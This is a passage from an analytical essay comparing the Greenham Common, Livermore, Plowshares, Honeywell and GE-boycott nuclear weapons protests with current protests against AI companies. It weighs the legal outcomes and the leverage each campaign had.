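Forty-four women climbed into the base on New Year's Day 1983 and danced on the half-built missile bunkers. Magistrates offered not to jail them if they promised to keep the peace. Thirty-six refused and went to prison for two weeks. In April about 70,000 people formed a 14-mile chain from Greenham to two other nuclear weapons sites, at Aldermaston and Burghfield, while 200 women dressed as teddy bears got into the base.

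In late October 1983, the women let the police believe they were planning a Halloween party, came dressed as witches, and cut down about four miles of the nine-mile fence with bolt cutters. The first missiles arrived two weeks later anyway. On 11 December, 50,000 women surrounded the base, holding up mirrors to reflect it back at itself. They pulled down more of the fence that day, and police made hundreds of arrests.

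Cutting the fence embarrassed the government, which had told people that these weapons kept them safe, because a few dozen women had reached the bunkers on foot. The Ministry of Defence warned that terrorists might get in by posing as protesters, and asked for more police. Campaigners saw this as another attempt to get rid of them, but the worry was sensible, and it meant the ministry had to take each break-in seriously even though it knew the women were harmless.

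Once the missiles were in place, the women found a weakness in the military's plan for using them. The missiles were an easy target in their bunkers, so in a crisis convoys of launchers would drive out and hide in the countryside. The crews had to practise this on public roads. Campaigners watched the gates at night. When a convoy left, local supporters such as Lynette Edwell and Evelyn Parker raised the alarm through a telephone chain, and people across southern England went out to look for it. Protesters followed the launchers to Salisbury Plain, the army's training area, and sometimes got in their way.

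The tracking showed that the convoys could not leave unnoticed, at least in peacetime. In a war, soldiers would presumably have cleared the roads, so the women probably never reduced the missiles' military value by much. They did keep the missiles in the news after the big crowds had gone home. AI protesters can't use the same tactic because they have no convoys to follow.

### Common land

Newbury District Council evicted the camp in September 1982, and the women set up another nearby within days. After another eviction, in April 1984, many of them were back by nightfall. Bailiffs could do little to deter them because they owned very little and were willing to sleep in the open. By then there were camps at several of the gates, each named after a colour, so clearing one left the others in place.

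In 1985 the defence secretary issued byelaws under the Military Lands Act 1892 that made it an offence to enter the Greenham Common base without permission, and courts sent hundreds of women to prison for trespass that spring. Two of the women prosecuted, Jean Hutchinson and Georgina Smith, argued that the byelaws were invalid.

Greenham Common was common land. Sixty-two local people, known as commoners, held old rights over it, such as the right to graze animals. The 1892 Act let the minister make byelaws to keep people off military land, but only if they did not "take away or prejudicially affect any right of common", as quoted in a later judgment on BAILII. The Greenham byelaws applied to everyone, including the commoners.

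Reading Crown Court ruled in favour of the two women on 25 February 1988. A week later, an MP asked the government how it would respond, and the minister, Roger Freeman, said only that he had asked for legal advice, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. Prosecutors appealed and won in the Divisional Court. The women then appealed to the House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, where five judges decided the case in *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Hutchinson and Smith* (1990).

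The judges had to decide whether they could save the byelaws by reading in an exception for the commoners. Courts sometimes do this when only part of a rule goes too far. According to the case summary *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hutchinson; Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith*, the exception would have defeated the byelaws' purpose, because a base that 62 people could enter freely wouldn't be secure. The byelaws were therefore entirely invalid, and Hutchinson and Smith could rely on this even though they weren't commoners.

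The women's biggest victory in court rested on the 1892 Act's protection for grazing rights, not on whether nuclear weapons were dangerous. It also depended on their opponent being the state. A minister can make rules only within the powers that Parliament has granted, so a defendant can ask a court whether the rules are lawful. OpenAI relies on the same trespass law as any other owner and doesn't need to make rules to keep people off its premises, so protesters at its Mission Bay offices are unlikely to have a similar defence.

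Some Greenham women had already brought a more ambitious lawsuit in New York, against President Reagan, to stop the missiles from coming. The court dismissed the case because it thought politicians should decide the question.

The 1990 ruling came too late to affect the missiles, which were already leaving under a treaty. The last left in 1991. A few women stayed for another nine years to protest against Trident, Britain's own nuclear missile submarines, and closed the camp in September 2000. One protester, 22-year-old Helen Thomas, had died there after a police vehicle hit her in 1989.

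### The Livermore Action Group

The University of California ran the federally owned Livermore laboratory under a contract with the Department of Energy, so opponents of the laboratory's weapons work had first targeted the university. *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022) lists files from the late 1970s on the contract's renewal, a meeting of the university's regents and a project to convert the laboratory to other work.

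The University of California's regents were an attractive target for protesters because they met in the state and had to consider the university's reputation. They could have given up the contract to run the laboratory, but the federal government could then have hired another operator to run the same buildings with much the same staff. In 2007 it transferred the laboratory to a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel, and the weapons work continued.

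Activists in Berkeley founded the Livermore Action Group in October 1981 to block the laboratory's gates. They organised themselves into small affinity groups whose members already had something in common, such as a church, a neighbourhood or a friendship. Members trained together, looked after each other during arrests and stayed in touch with whoever was in jail. Each group sent a delegate, or "spoke", to a council that made the main decisions about a protest. The delegates took proposals back to their groups and returned with objections until everyone could accept the plan.

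Making decisions this way can be maddeningly slow. But nobody joins a blockade because a leader told them to, and people who have discussed a plan with nine friends are less likely to leave when the police arrive. The historian Barbara Epstein joined the group and went to jail with about a thousand others, according to the University of California Press, which published her study of the movement, *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution*, in 1991. She argued that the activists wanted to base all of society on equality and nonviolence. If so, the meetings were part of what they were fighting for as well as a way to organise.

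The early blockades at Livermore were small. On 1 March 1982 a handful of people blocked the south gate, and most of them got a week in the county jail, as one of them recalled in *Livermore, thirty years on* (Waging Nonviolence, 2012).

### The blockade of June 1982

*Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) reports that the blockade of Monday 21 June 1982 was the fifth since February and by far the largest, with about 4,000 protesters. The protesters closed every entrance before dawn, and police were making arrests by half past five.

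The organisers wanted the arrests to take as long as possible. Protesters sat down in the road in waves, so that each time the police cleared one line, another formed a little further on. For each arrest, officers had to announce the offence, pose for a photograph, handcuff the protester and walk or drag them away. Supporters called "minglers", who didn't intend to be arrested, joined each line to make it look bigger and left when the police came near.

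By half past one the police had arrested 1,332 people, and they arrested another 89 the next day. Ets-Hokin gives a slightly lower total of 1,360 arrests but a much higher estimate of 7,000 demonstrators over two days.

An assistant director of the laboratory put the security bill for Monday at between $500,000 and $1 million. Stallone compared this to what Livermore spent on developing nuclear weapons in an average working day. Four thousand people had spent months preparing for the blockade, and although the comparison makes it sound expensive, the government could easily afford such a bill once or twice a year.

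The county would have had to pay for more than a thousand jury trials, so prosecutors reduced the charges to jaywalking. All the protesters were free by midnight on Wednesday.

In the same month, Bill Perry spoke in public for the first time about leaving the laboratory. He had resigned in May as its head of public relations, a job with a $50,000 salary and a staff of 25. The newspaper issue that carried Stallone's report, *Blockading the bombmakers* (1982), described how Perry had handled the first blockades. He trained "bright, good-looking, articulate scientists" to appear on television, and promoted the idea that laboratory staff were as opposed to war as the demonstrators. He also invited reporters inside the fence, where they would hear less from the protesters.

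Perry had come to think that none of the job's attractions could justify helping to make nuclear weapons. The hunger strikers at Anthropic and DeepMind were hoping for this kind of defection. But he said that no single event had made him leave, and he quit five weeks before the big blockade. Answering the protesters' charges was part of his work, so the smaller blockades may have kept him thinking about the question, but it would be unfair to credit them with more than that.

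### Jail in June 1983

The group came back a year later, on 20 June 1983. Between 2,500 and 4,000 people took part, and about 1,000 police officers met them. Stallone reported on this blockade too, in the same newspaper's issue headed *Wartime for Bonzo?*, and counted 980 adult and 72 juvenile arrests. Police at first didn't want to arrest a group of about fifty teenagers and younger children, and kept moving them to the side of the road. After half an hour the officers realised that they were dragging away the same children over and over.

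This time the county wanted to prevent a third big blockade, so the deputy district attorney, Joe Hurley, asked for two years' probation on top of 11 days in jail or a $250 fine. Most of the protesters had expected to plead guilty and serve a few days. Under probation, anyone who blocked another gate could go to jail for up to six months. It would have worked much like the order that kept Reichstadter away from OpenAI, except that it would have covered a thousand people.

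The protesters refused to go to court and sat down in the large circus tents where the county was holding them, in the grounds of Santa Rita jail. They demanded that the court sentence everyone alike, so that it couldn't single out the organisers. The judge, John Lewis, responded by insisting on the full $1,000 bail where a 10% bond was usual. He also threatened 45 days in jail for anyone who pleaded not guilty to get out quickly and later lost at trial. The protesters' lawyers tried to have him removed from the case, pointing out that he belonged to a private local club with close links to the laboratory.

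The hundreds of detained protesters had nothing else to do, which made conditions ideal for making decisions by consensus. The men and the women each had ten telephones in their tents, so the two groups could keep in touch. Protesters held workshops and talent shows, and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers and was among those arrested, lectured on the national security state. Waging Nonviolence describes a young man who admitted to the judge that he had only come along for a lark with his friends. After two weeks in detention, he said, "thanks to you, judge, now I'm an anti-nuclear activist!"

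The tents alone cost the county $20,000 a day, and Hurley gave in. He would have accepted five days or $150, but the judges insisted on eight days or $240. The delegates took that offer to their groups, everyone agreed, and by 4 July nearly all of them had been released.

The fine ended up only $10 below what Hurley had first asked for, but because there were so many protesters, they won the right to come back without facing six months in jail. Wynd Kaufmyn, on trial alone, had no such leverage over her sentence. Ten jailed AI protesters can refuse a deal as stubbornly as a thousand can, but they would have less leverage because the authorities could hold them without renting a tent.

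Even so, the Livermore Action Group had passed its peak. Haber (1983), in *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*, counted more than 2,000 activists in 200 affinity groups, but 20% fewer blockaders than the year before. Haber, an organiser, thought the group had come to value getting arrested too highly. People with jobs and children couldn't spend a fortnight held in a tent, and those who could were treated as heroes. The members were mostly white and middle class. Although the movement prided itself on having no leaders, thirty or forty people did most of the organising.

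The editors who had published Stallone's reports had similar doubts. They asked whether an event that depended on television coverage was worth so much work and jail time, and whether the politics came across on screen at all.

Haber and her allies persuaded the group to plan further ahead and to add lawful rallies and local organising. The organisers held no big blockade in 1984 because they feared it would be a smaller repeat of the earlier ones, and the group broke up in 1985. Protests at the laboratory continued without it. Nuclear Resister, a newsletter about jailed activists, described a later Hiroshima Day rally of about 85 people. Police arrested 30 for blocking an entrance and released them within hours.

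### Necessity at Livermore

At least one Livermore blockader won a jury acquittal with the necessity defence. John Lemnitzer, a Lutheran minister, took part in a blockade on 1 February 1982, and prosecutors charged him with wilfully and maliciously obstructing a road. The judge let him present evidence that the laboratory's work on first-strike weapons threatened overwhelming harm, that lawful protest had proved futile, and that blocking the entrance was the lesser evil. The first jury couldn't agree, and a second acquitted him, according to Aldridge and Stark's *Nuclear War, Citizen Intervention, and the Necessity Defense* (1986).

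Both writers supported the protesters. Robert Aldridge, a former missile engineer, testified for them at their trials, and Virginia Stark, a law student, had worked on their appeals. They argued that juries usually acquitted when judges let them consider the necessity defense, and they wanted judges to allow this defense more often. They objected to the term "civil disobedience" because it concedes that the protester has broken the law, and preferred "citizen intervention".

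Their figures need careful reading because the cases that reached a jury weren't typical. Judges who allowed the defence had probably heard better evidence than those who refused it. Still, Lemnitzer's acquittal shows that a California jury could accept the argument about a danger that was neither certain nor immediate. Aldridge and Stark thought that courts should judge how imminent a harm is by how long it would take to prevent. On that view, a slow threat can be imminent if people have to start early to prevent it, which AI protesters also believe.

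Other California judges wouldn't let juries hear this defence. The defendants in *People v. Weber* (1984), convicted after protests at a San Diego submarine base and a defence company, appealed after their trial court refused it. Two had been sentenced to six months, with 45 days suspended. In 1985 another judge refused the defence to 11 people arrested at an aerospace conference. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he said that a municipal court judge shouldn't "be breaking new ground on the issue" and more or less invited them to appeal.

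### Did protest bring about the INF Treaty?

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the ones at Greenham, as the women had demanded. The sociologist Martin Shaw argues that the protests contributed decisively to the missiles' removal.

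The case against him is strong. Reagan had proposed the basic bargain, known as the zero option, in November 1981. If the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar missiles, the United States wouldn't deploy its own. At the time, the Greenham camp was ten weeks old and few people had heard of it.

Protesters then failed to stop the deployment. In June 1983 Margaret Thatcher won a 144-seat majority against a Labour Party that had promised to refuse cruise missiles. The missiles arrived on schedule that November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, after the West had shown it would go through with the deployment, and eventually accepted terms very close to Reagan's offer. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850.

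If the protesters had succeeded in 1983, Moscow would have had less reason to make this trade, because it would have got the American missiles out of Europe for nothing. The protests may even have delayed a deal by giving Soviet leaders hope that they could avoid one.

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives a different account in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), where he treats the zero option as partly a product of protest. In October 1981 hundreds of thousands of people had marched in Bonn, London and other European capitals, and Western governments badly needed to look interested in disarmament. Some of Reagan's officials liked the zero option because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it, but Gorbachev later accepted it. Several prominent Western figures, including Henry Kissinger, disliked the resulting treaty, but refusing his own proposal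 would have been very awkward for Reagan.

This is probably the best argument that protest mattered. It also bears on the AI campaigners' demand for a conditional pledge, which critics dismiss as a promise that will never take effect. Reagan's officials expected much the same of their 1981 proposal, but six years later it committed them to giving up a whole class of weapons.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how Western scientists and doctors influenced Soviet policy through their contacts with reformers in Moscow. Gorbachev had refused to sign a treaty on these missiles unless Reagan also limited his plans for a missile shield in space. The physicist Andrei Sakharov criticised this condition in February 1987, at a Moscow forum that many Western scientists attended, and Gorbachev dropped it two weeks later. This supports the view that people outside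 government can affect arms control, but it is much weaker evidence about Greenham, because talking to officials at conferences is very different from cutting a fence.

Campaigners also quote Gorbachev as crediting "the Greenham women and the peace movements of Europe". Rebecca Johnson, who lived at the camp for five years, has often repeated the remark. It is usually quoted second-hand, and a politician who wants to be remembered as a peacemaker has good reason to be generous to peace campaigners. It is still some evidence of their influence, because Gorbachev had to judge whether Western governments would take advantage of a concession, and large peace movements made that less likely.

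The Netherlands offers perhaps the clearest sign that protest changed a government's behaviour. It was supposed to take 48 cruise missiles, but Dutch ministers, facing enormous demonstrations and a divided parliament, put off their decision until November 1985. The INF Treaty was signed before any of the missiles arrived.

The protests probably helped get the zero option proposed and made it hard for Western leaders to withdraw it. The proposal still needed Gorbachev's agreement, and he had economic and political reasons of his own to accept it. Shaw's "decisively" is too strong for Europe's peace movement as a whole and much too strong for one camp, although Greenham was the best-known part of that movement in Britain.

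Many of the women wanted Britain to refuse the missiles whatever the Soviet Union did, but the missiles left because both sides agreed to give them up together and let inspectors check. That agreement is much closer to what PauseAI wants from governments than to Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop by itself.

### What changed at Livermore

There was no such result at Livermore, where the weapons work continued during and after the blockades. In 1986 the MX missile, which the Livermore Action Group had also tried to stop, entered service with a warhead the laboratory had designed.

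Waging Nonviolence argues that worldwide protest in those years created the conditions for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, and that the blockades made a modest contribution. The end of nuclear testing did affect Livermore more than any blockade, because its designers could no longer explode the weapons they designed. But the United States stopped testing in 1992, a decade after the big blockade and after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and by then the laboratory was receiving large sums to study warheads with computers and lasers instead. There are too many steps between the Livermore blockades and the test ban to trace the connection with confidence.

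The Livermore blockades did little to stop the laboratory, but they had clearer effects on the protesters. People who had sat in the tents went on to campaign against American policy in Central America, and some of them trained others. Starhawk, a writer and activist who knew the movement well, traced the methods of the 1999 blockade of the World Trade Organization in Seattle back to these protests. The Seattle blockaders also used affinity groups and a council of delegates, and they disrupted a meeting of the world's trade ministers.

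The protests also suggest that size alone wouldn't solve Stop AI's problem. A thousand jailed protesters made a county prosecutor back down within two weeks because their demand was easy for him to meet. They lacked that leverage over the federal government, which wanted nuclear weapons and could pay for the police.

### The sites compared

Protesters at Greenham could get in the way of the missiles, and those at Livermore could keep weapons designers out of their laboratories. At an AI company's office, protesters can delay only the staff, who can work from home for a day.

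| | Greenham Common | Livermore | AI company offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The British government, with the US Air Force using the base | The US government, with the University of California running the laboratory | Private companies or their landlords |
| What is there | 96 cruise missiles, from 1983 to 1991 | Weapons designers and their laboratories | Researchers and executives, but few of the computers |
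| Length of protest | 19 years without a break | Repeated blockades from 1982, then smaller annual protests | Since 2023, mostly for a few hours at a time, with fasts of up to 30 days |
| Peak numbers | 50,000 around the base in December 1983 | 4,000 to 7,000 in June 1982 | Hundreds, in February and July 2026 |
| Arrests | Hundreds in one day in December 1983 | About 1,400 in June 1982 and 1,052 in June 1983 | 13 at most in one day |
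| Main demand | Remove the cruise missiles | Stop designing nuclear weapons | From a conditional pledge to a permanent ban |
| Who could grant it | The British and American governments | The US government; the university could only stop running the laboratory | Each company for its own work, and governments for everyone's |

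## Nuclear weapons protests aimed at companies

Private companies made the missiles that women protested against at Greenham Common, as well as many of the parts for other nuclear weapons, so some campaigners took their protests to these government contractors. They feared the same war as the blockaders at Livermore and sometimes used the same methods, so any difference in results might be due to the change of target. Two of the companies, General Electric and Honeywell, eventually got rid of the business that the protesters objected to, but both denied that the protests were the reason.

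### Hammers at General Electric

On 9 September 1980, six men and two women walked into a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, near Philadelphia. The plant assembled re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry nuclear warheads down through the atmosphere to their targets. The eight beat two of the cones with hammers and poured blood over blueprints. They became known as the Plowshares Eight, after the line in the Bible about beating swords into ploughshares. Two of them, the Jesuit priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, had been famous since they burned draft files during the Vietnam War.

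The group didn't know where in the huge building GE kept the cones. Berrigan (2015) writes in *Swords Into Plowshares* that they found them in about two minutes. The police then wanted to know who had leaked the location, but Berrigan credited the Holy Spirit.

The eight had come to disable some weapons themselves, so they made no demand of GE. "We knew what they make there—it's not washing machines," said Carl Kabat, another priest in the group, according to America, a Catholic magazine. One of the eight had said during the planning that the action would be worth doing even if nobody understood it or followed their example.

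The Plowshares Eight did very little damage to GE's finances. Prosecutors put the cost at about $28,000, according to Carelli (1989), in *"Plowshares Eight" Denied Supreme Court Appeal*. The group's statement accused GE of taking $3 million a day from the public treasury, and at that rate GE would have recovered the $28,000 in under 15 minutes.

GE could then leave the prosecution to the state of Pennsylvania, much as OpenAI later left Wynd Kaufmyn's to San Francisco's prosecutors. At the trial in 1981, the judge refused to let the defendants call experts on nuclear weapons. They turned their backs on him, walked out and demonstrated at GE again. When they stayed there the next day, police arrested them at the gates and brought them back to court in handcuffs, according to Common Dreams (2020). The jury convicted all eight of burglary, conspiracy and criminal mischief, and the judge sentenced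 four of them to prison terms of three to ten years.

An appeals court ordered a new trial in 1984. Pennsylvania excuses some property crimes if the defendant reasonably believed they were necessary to avert an imminent public disaster. Brosky (1984), in *Com. v. Berrigan*, wrote that the defendants could hardly show their belief was reasonable if the trial judge wouldn't let anyone testify about the weapons. He also rejected the objection that eight people with hammers couldn't prevent a nuclear war, because the bombs wouldn't work without these parts and destroying a few might prevent some of the harm. AI protesters would struggle to use this argument, since damaging or blocking an office door doesn't stop an AI model from working.

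In November 1985 Pennsylvania's supreme court reversed the ruling by four votes to three, according to *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1985), so no jury ever heard the experts. Two years later the appeals court upheld the convictions by five to four but ordered new sentences, finding that the trial judge had been biased. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1989. *Eight Sentenced In 1980 Protest At Nuclear Unit* (Hinds, 1990) reports that in April 1990 a court sentenced the eight to the time they had already served, which ranged from five days to 17½ months.

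The case had taken almost ten years, and GE was still making weapons. The eight had more influence on other activists than on GE. Activists carried out more than 100 similar actions over the next four decades, by Common Dreams' count.

### The Honeywell Project

In December 1968, 25 people met in Minneapolis to plan a campaign against Honeywell. The company, best known for its thermostats, was also Minnesota's largest military contractor. It made cluster bombs for the Vietnam War. These bombs burst open in the air and scatter hundreds of small explosives. Marv Davidov, who founded the Honeywell Project, carried around a deactivated explosive the size of a softball to show people.

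In 1969 Davidov met Honeywell's chairman, James Binger, and offered to bring in people who could convert the weapons plants to peaceful products without losing jobs. Binger didn't take up the offer, according to the St. Louis Park Historical Society's *The Honeywell Project*, which relies largely on Davidov's own account. Honeywell could have agreed and stayed in business, though, because it already made many products besides bombs.

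Unlike the Livermore laboratory, Honeywell had shares that anyone could buy, so campaigners could also put pressure on the company through its owners. Sympathetic shareholders planned to force a vote on its military contracts at the annual meeting on 28 April 1970. About 3,000 people marched to the headquarters that day. Some smashed windows and pushed their way in, and Binger closed the meeting after 14 minutes without a vote. Organisers suspected FBI infiltrators of encouraging the violence. The FBI later admitted infiltrating the group but denied wrongdoing, according to Waging Nonviolence's *A 40-year fight against cluster bombs offers lessons* (2025), and the campaigners' lawsuit ended in a $70,000 settlement.

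The project faded when the war ended in 1975. Davidov and others revived it in 1981, when many people feared a nuclear war. By then Honeywell was working on guidance systems for the Pershing II, a missile that NATO planned to station in Europe in addition to the cruise missiles at Greenham Common.

At first the revived group held weekly vigils outside the company's offices. After many months, a rumour spread that the new chairman, Edson Spencer, had said they could stand there until hell froze over as long as they didn't cause trouble. The remark, whether or not he made it, illustrates the weakness of a lawful picket, which is that the company can ignore it. In November 1982 the protesters padlocked and barricaded the headquarters doors. The police took more than 20 hours to arrive and then arrested 36 people.

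Bigger blockades followed. Police arrested 151 people in April 1983, including Erica Bouza, whose husband was the city's police chief. On 24 October they arrested 577. Larry Dunham, who took part, told Waging Nonviolence that the crowd had closed the headquarters for at least 12 hours. He said one aim was to overwhelm the courts with arrests. Estimates of total arrests in the 1980s range from nearly 2,000 to about 2,200.

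These defendants did much better in court than Kaufmyn or the Plowshares Eight. Waging Nonviolence reports 85 trials and 67 acquittals. Minnesota's trespass law may help to explain this. In a 1984 case about Honeywell protesters, the state's supreme court ruled that prosecutors in trespass cases had to prove the defendant had no claim of right to be there, and that defendants could tell the jury why they had come. The acquittals didn't require Honeywell to stop any of its production.

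Some employees took the protesters' side. Mark Paquette, an engineer, quit his job on a nuclear missile system and joined the demonstrations. Bill Weinstein, who wrote marketing copy for Honeywell, resigned in 1984 and wrote to the organisers that their protests made the company acknowledge that its business might be "morally repugnant". He said every colleague he had discussed the work with found it sordid. His colleagues probably chose carefully whom they said that to, but his letter is better evidence of an effect on staff than anything the AI hunger strikers have produced. However, a few resignations seem unlikely to have troubled a company with tens of thousands of employees.

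### Why Honeywell left

In April 1986 Spencer told reporters that 18 years of protest had not affected Honeywell's business decisions (Schroeder, 1986, *Honeywell annual meeting takes place, Marv Davidov and other protestors speak*). He also argued that a strong defence was the way to keep the peace. Aerospace and defence brought in 27% of Honeywell's earnings at the time.

Three years later, Honeywell announced it would cut back its weapons business. It cited a low share price and flat growth in defence. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Honeywell Steers Course Away From Weapons* added that an investor group had threatened to seek control of the company unless managers raised the share price. The plan included layoffs and a large share buyback, and the stock rose sharply when Honeywell announced it.

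According to Simley and Stanfel's company history, *Alliant Techsystems Inc*, Honeywell's defence businesses made huge losses in 1986 and 1988 because of cost overruns, and improving relations with the Soviet Union made the market look worse. The new chief executive, James Renier, tried to sell the weapons divisions but couldn't find an acceptable buyer. In October 1990 he turned them into a separate company, Alliant Techsystems, and gave Honeywell's shareholders one Alliant share for every four Honeywell shares they held.

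Davidov believed the protests had been a major factor. That's possible, since the weapons had given Honeywell public relations problems for two decades, and Renier told the new company not to use the Honeywell name. But the biggest blockade had taken place seven years earlier. Impatient investors and a weapons division that was less profitable than Honeywell's other businesses would have given Renier enough reason to act even without the protests.

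Dragseth concludes in *Why did high-tech giant Honeywell trigger a decades-long public protest?* that the campaign never really met its goal of converting the company's military projects to peaceful work. On the day Honeywell split off its weapons business as Alliant, the same shareholders owned both companies. Alliant was the Pentagon's 17th largest contractor, and within months it was making shells for the Gulf War.

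### The boycott of General Electric

INFACT, the campaign group that had organised a boycott of Nestlé over its baby formula, began campaigning against about a dozen makers of nuclear weapons in 1984, then narrowed the list to three and finally to GE. GE worked on more nuclear weapons systems than any other company and also sold light bulbs and refrigerators to the public. INFACT demanded that GE stop producing and promoting nuclear weapons, and launched a boycott of its products on 12 June 1986.

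The word "promoting" was important because GE said it only filled government orders. Kathryn Mulvey, INFACT's director, replied in Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001) that the company helped create those orders by lobbying Congress, and that its board included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If she was right, persuading GE to leave the nuclear weapons business could reduce demand for the weapons as well as change who supplied them.

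Campaigners put most of their effort into boycotting GE's scanners and other hospital equipment, because a single hospital order could be worth millions of dollars, while a family that bought a rival's light bulbs cost GE almost nothing. Doctors and nuns were also well placed to ask why a company that helped to diagnose cancer was building bombs. GE's sales staff had to answer for a division they didn't work in, and the company gave them briefing books on what to say.

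Jack Welch, GE's chief executive, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to meet several religious orders that supported INFACT's boycott of GE. He presumably met them because religious organisations owned hospitals and could buy their scanners elsewhere. GE still refused to meet INFACT itself. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic without getting a meeting with its chief executive.

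INFACT's figures for the boycott's size and its cost to GE are uncertain. By January 1989 more than 270,000 people had signed pledges, while the group estimated that over three million were taking part, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989). Mulvey later put the peak at more than four million. She said INFACT had documented at least $75 million in lost medical sales and guessed that the full loss was in the hundreds of millions. Her successor, Kelle Louaillier, gave a figure of over $50 million in ICAN's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*. Even a loss of $75 million over nearly seven years equaled only about half a day of GE's sales in 1990.

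On 23 November 1992 GE announced that it would sell its aerospace division, which included its nuclear weapons work, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. *General Electric on parole* (Burch, 1993) reports that the deal gave GE two seats on the buyer's board. INFACT called off the boycott in April 1993, when GE completed its exit.

GE called the sale a business decision. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, reported that people who followed the company thought it entirely consistent with GE's habit of shedding businesses that didn't meet its criteria. The Cold War had ended and military budgets were falling. One analyst, quoted in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit*, said many firms were responding by either leaving the industry or buying a bigger share of it.

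Mulvey replied that GE could have been one of the buyers. Analysts had thought it could gain a growing share of the shrinking market, so in her view its decision to leave showed that the boycott had changed its calculations. The boycott may have made leaving a little more attractive, especially since nuclear weapons had fallen from about 11% of GE's revenue to about 4% by her own figures, but it is unlikely to have done more than that. INFACT's successor, Corporate Accountability, has become more modest about the victory. Its *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993) said that the group had challenged GE "and won". *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability* (2024), which Hartung wrote with the group, says that the boycott "helped secure" GE's exit.

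### Where the weapons work went

Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and the new company kept working on re-entry vehicles in King of Prussia. Lockheed Martin (2014) announced a contract, potentially worth $452 million, to maintain the re-entry vehicles on the Minuteman III, the missile whose cones the Plowshares Eight had damaged. A later contract for the re-entry vehicle of the Sentinel, the Minuteman III's replacement, has grown to about $1.48 billion. GovConWire reports that this work will take place in King of Prussia until September 2032.

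The new owners were also harder to embarrass. Martin Marietta had no household product like GE's light bulbs for people to boycott, and it depended on military spending far more than GE had, so it had at least as much reason to lobby for weapons. Alliant made 97% of its sales to the military in 1995, and had recently started making rocket motors for nuclear missiles by buying a business that did so. At most, campaigners had helped move weapons work from companies that cared what shoppers thought to companies that sold very little to the public.

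Some of the protesters followed the weapons work to Alliant, where a group called Alliant Action held a vigil outside the headquarters at seven every Wednesday morning from 1996 to 2011. The company moved twice between Minneapolis suburbs and said its third building was "protester proof". Northrop Grumman, which bought the weapons business in 2018, announced in 2021 that it had stopped making cluster bombs and cited investors' concerns about human rights. Waging Nonviolence gives the long campaign some of the credit. More than 100 countries had also signed a treaty against cluster bombs by then, which probably worried investors more than the vigil did. Even so, a company with almost no consumer business had dropped a weapon partly because of its reputation, though it kept making missile guidance kits and automatic cannons.

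Companies sometimes returned to nuclear weapons work. In 1993 Martin Marietta took over the management of Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, from the telephone company AT&T, according to Physics Today (1993). Since 2017 a subsidiary of Honeywell has run it, though Renier had wanted to keep the Honeywell name off weapons. The modern Honeywell was formed by a merger in 1999, so its managers didn't exactly reverse his decision.

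The US government remained the customer throughout, and it could end production of a weapon no matter who owned the factory. When the INF Treaty abolished the Pershing II, it ended the need for Honeywell's guidance systems for that missile, regardless of what Honeywell or Davidov thought.

### AI companies with and without other businesses

OpenAI and Anthropic can't give up the work protesters object to and rely on other products, as GE and Honeywell did. Nearly everything they sell depends on their frontier models, so a demand to give up that work is close to a demand to shut down, although they could keep selling their existing models during a pause, at least for a while. Anthropic's new shareholders could in principle press it as Northrop's investors did, but they would be asking it to give up what they had bought shares in, rather than one embarrassing product among many.

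Google looks more like GE, since it had a very profitable advertising business long before ChatGPT. Campaigners could copy INFACT and approach the hospitals and universities that buy Google's cloud services, where one lost contract would matter more than thousands of people changing their search engine. But Google has built AI into its search engine, office software and cloud, whereas GE could sell its aerospace division without changing its light bulbs. Google could sell DeepMind, but this wouldn't help the protesters much, because the same researchers would presumably carry on under a new owner, perhaps one with fewer other products that campaigners could boycott.

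INFACT could call off its boycott when GE sold its weapons business because it had asked GE to get out of that business. PauseAI and Stop AI want the work itself to stop, so a sale would not meet their demand, and they would have to protest at the buyer's offices instead.

The weapons campaigns are a better guide for protesters who object to a particular use of AI. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage, after thousands of its employees signed a protest letter. Google could easily afford to lose the contract. Palantir, a data company, took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off Israeli spy agencies' access to cloud services they were using for surveillance of Palestinians. Waging Nonviolence attributes the decision to pressure from employees, though a newspaper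 investigation that exposed the surveillance a month earlier also put pressure on the company. The people who picketed OpenAI over its Pentagon contract in March 2026 made a similar demand, which the company could meet without delaying its next model.

AI companies have one weakness that weapons contractors lacked. INFACT had to target scanners because the public doesn't buy re-entry vehicles. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so a group such as QuitGPT can boycott the product it objects to. But OpenAI has so many customers that none of them can end the work by cancelling an order, as the US government could with a missile. A government that wanted to stop frontier AI would have to do it by law.

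## What a company can grant and what only a government can

An AI company can meet some of the protesters' demands on its own. Google can publish a safety report on the day it releases a model, Anthropic can put Elliot Callender's warning on its products, and OpenAI can end a Pentagon contract. Any of these might lose the company money or embarrass it, but it could keep building its next model.

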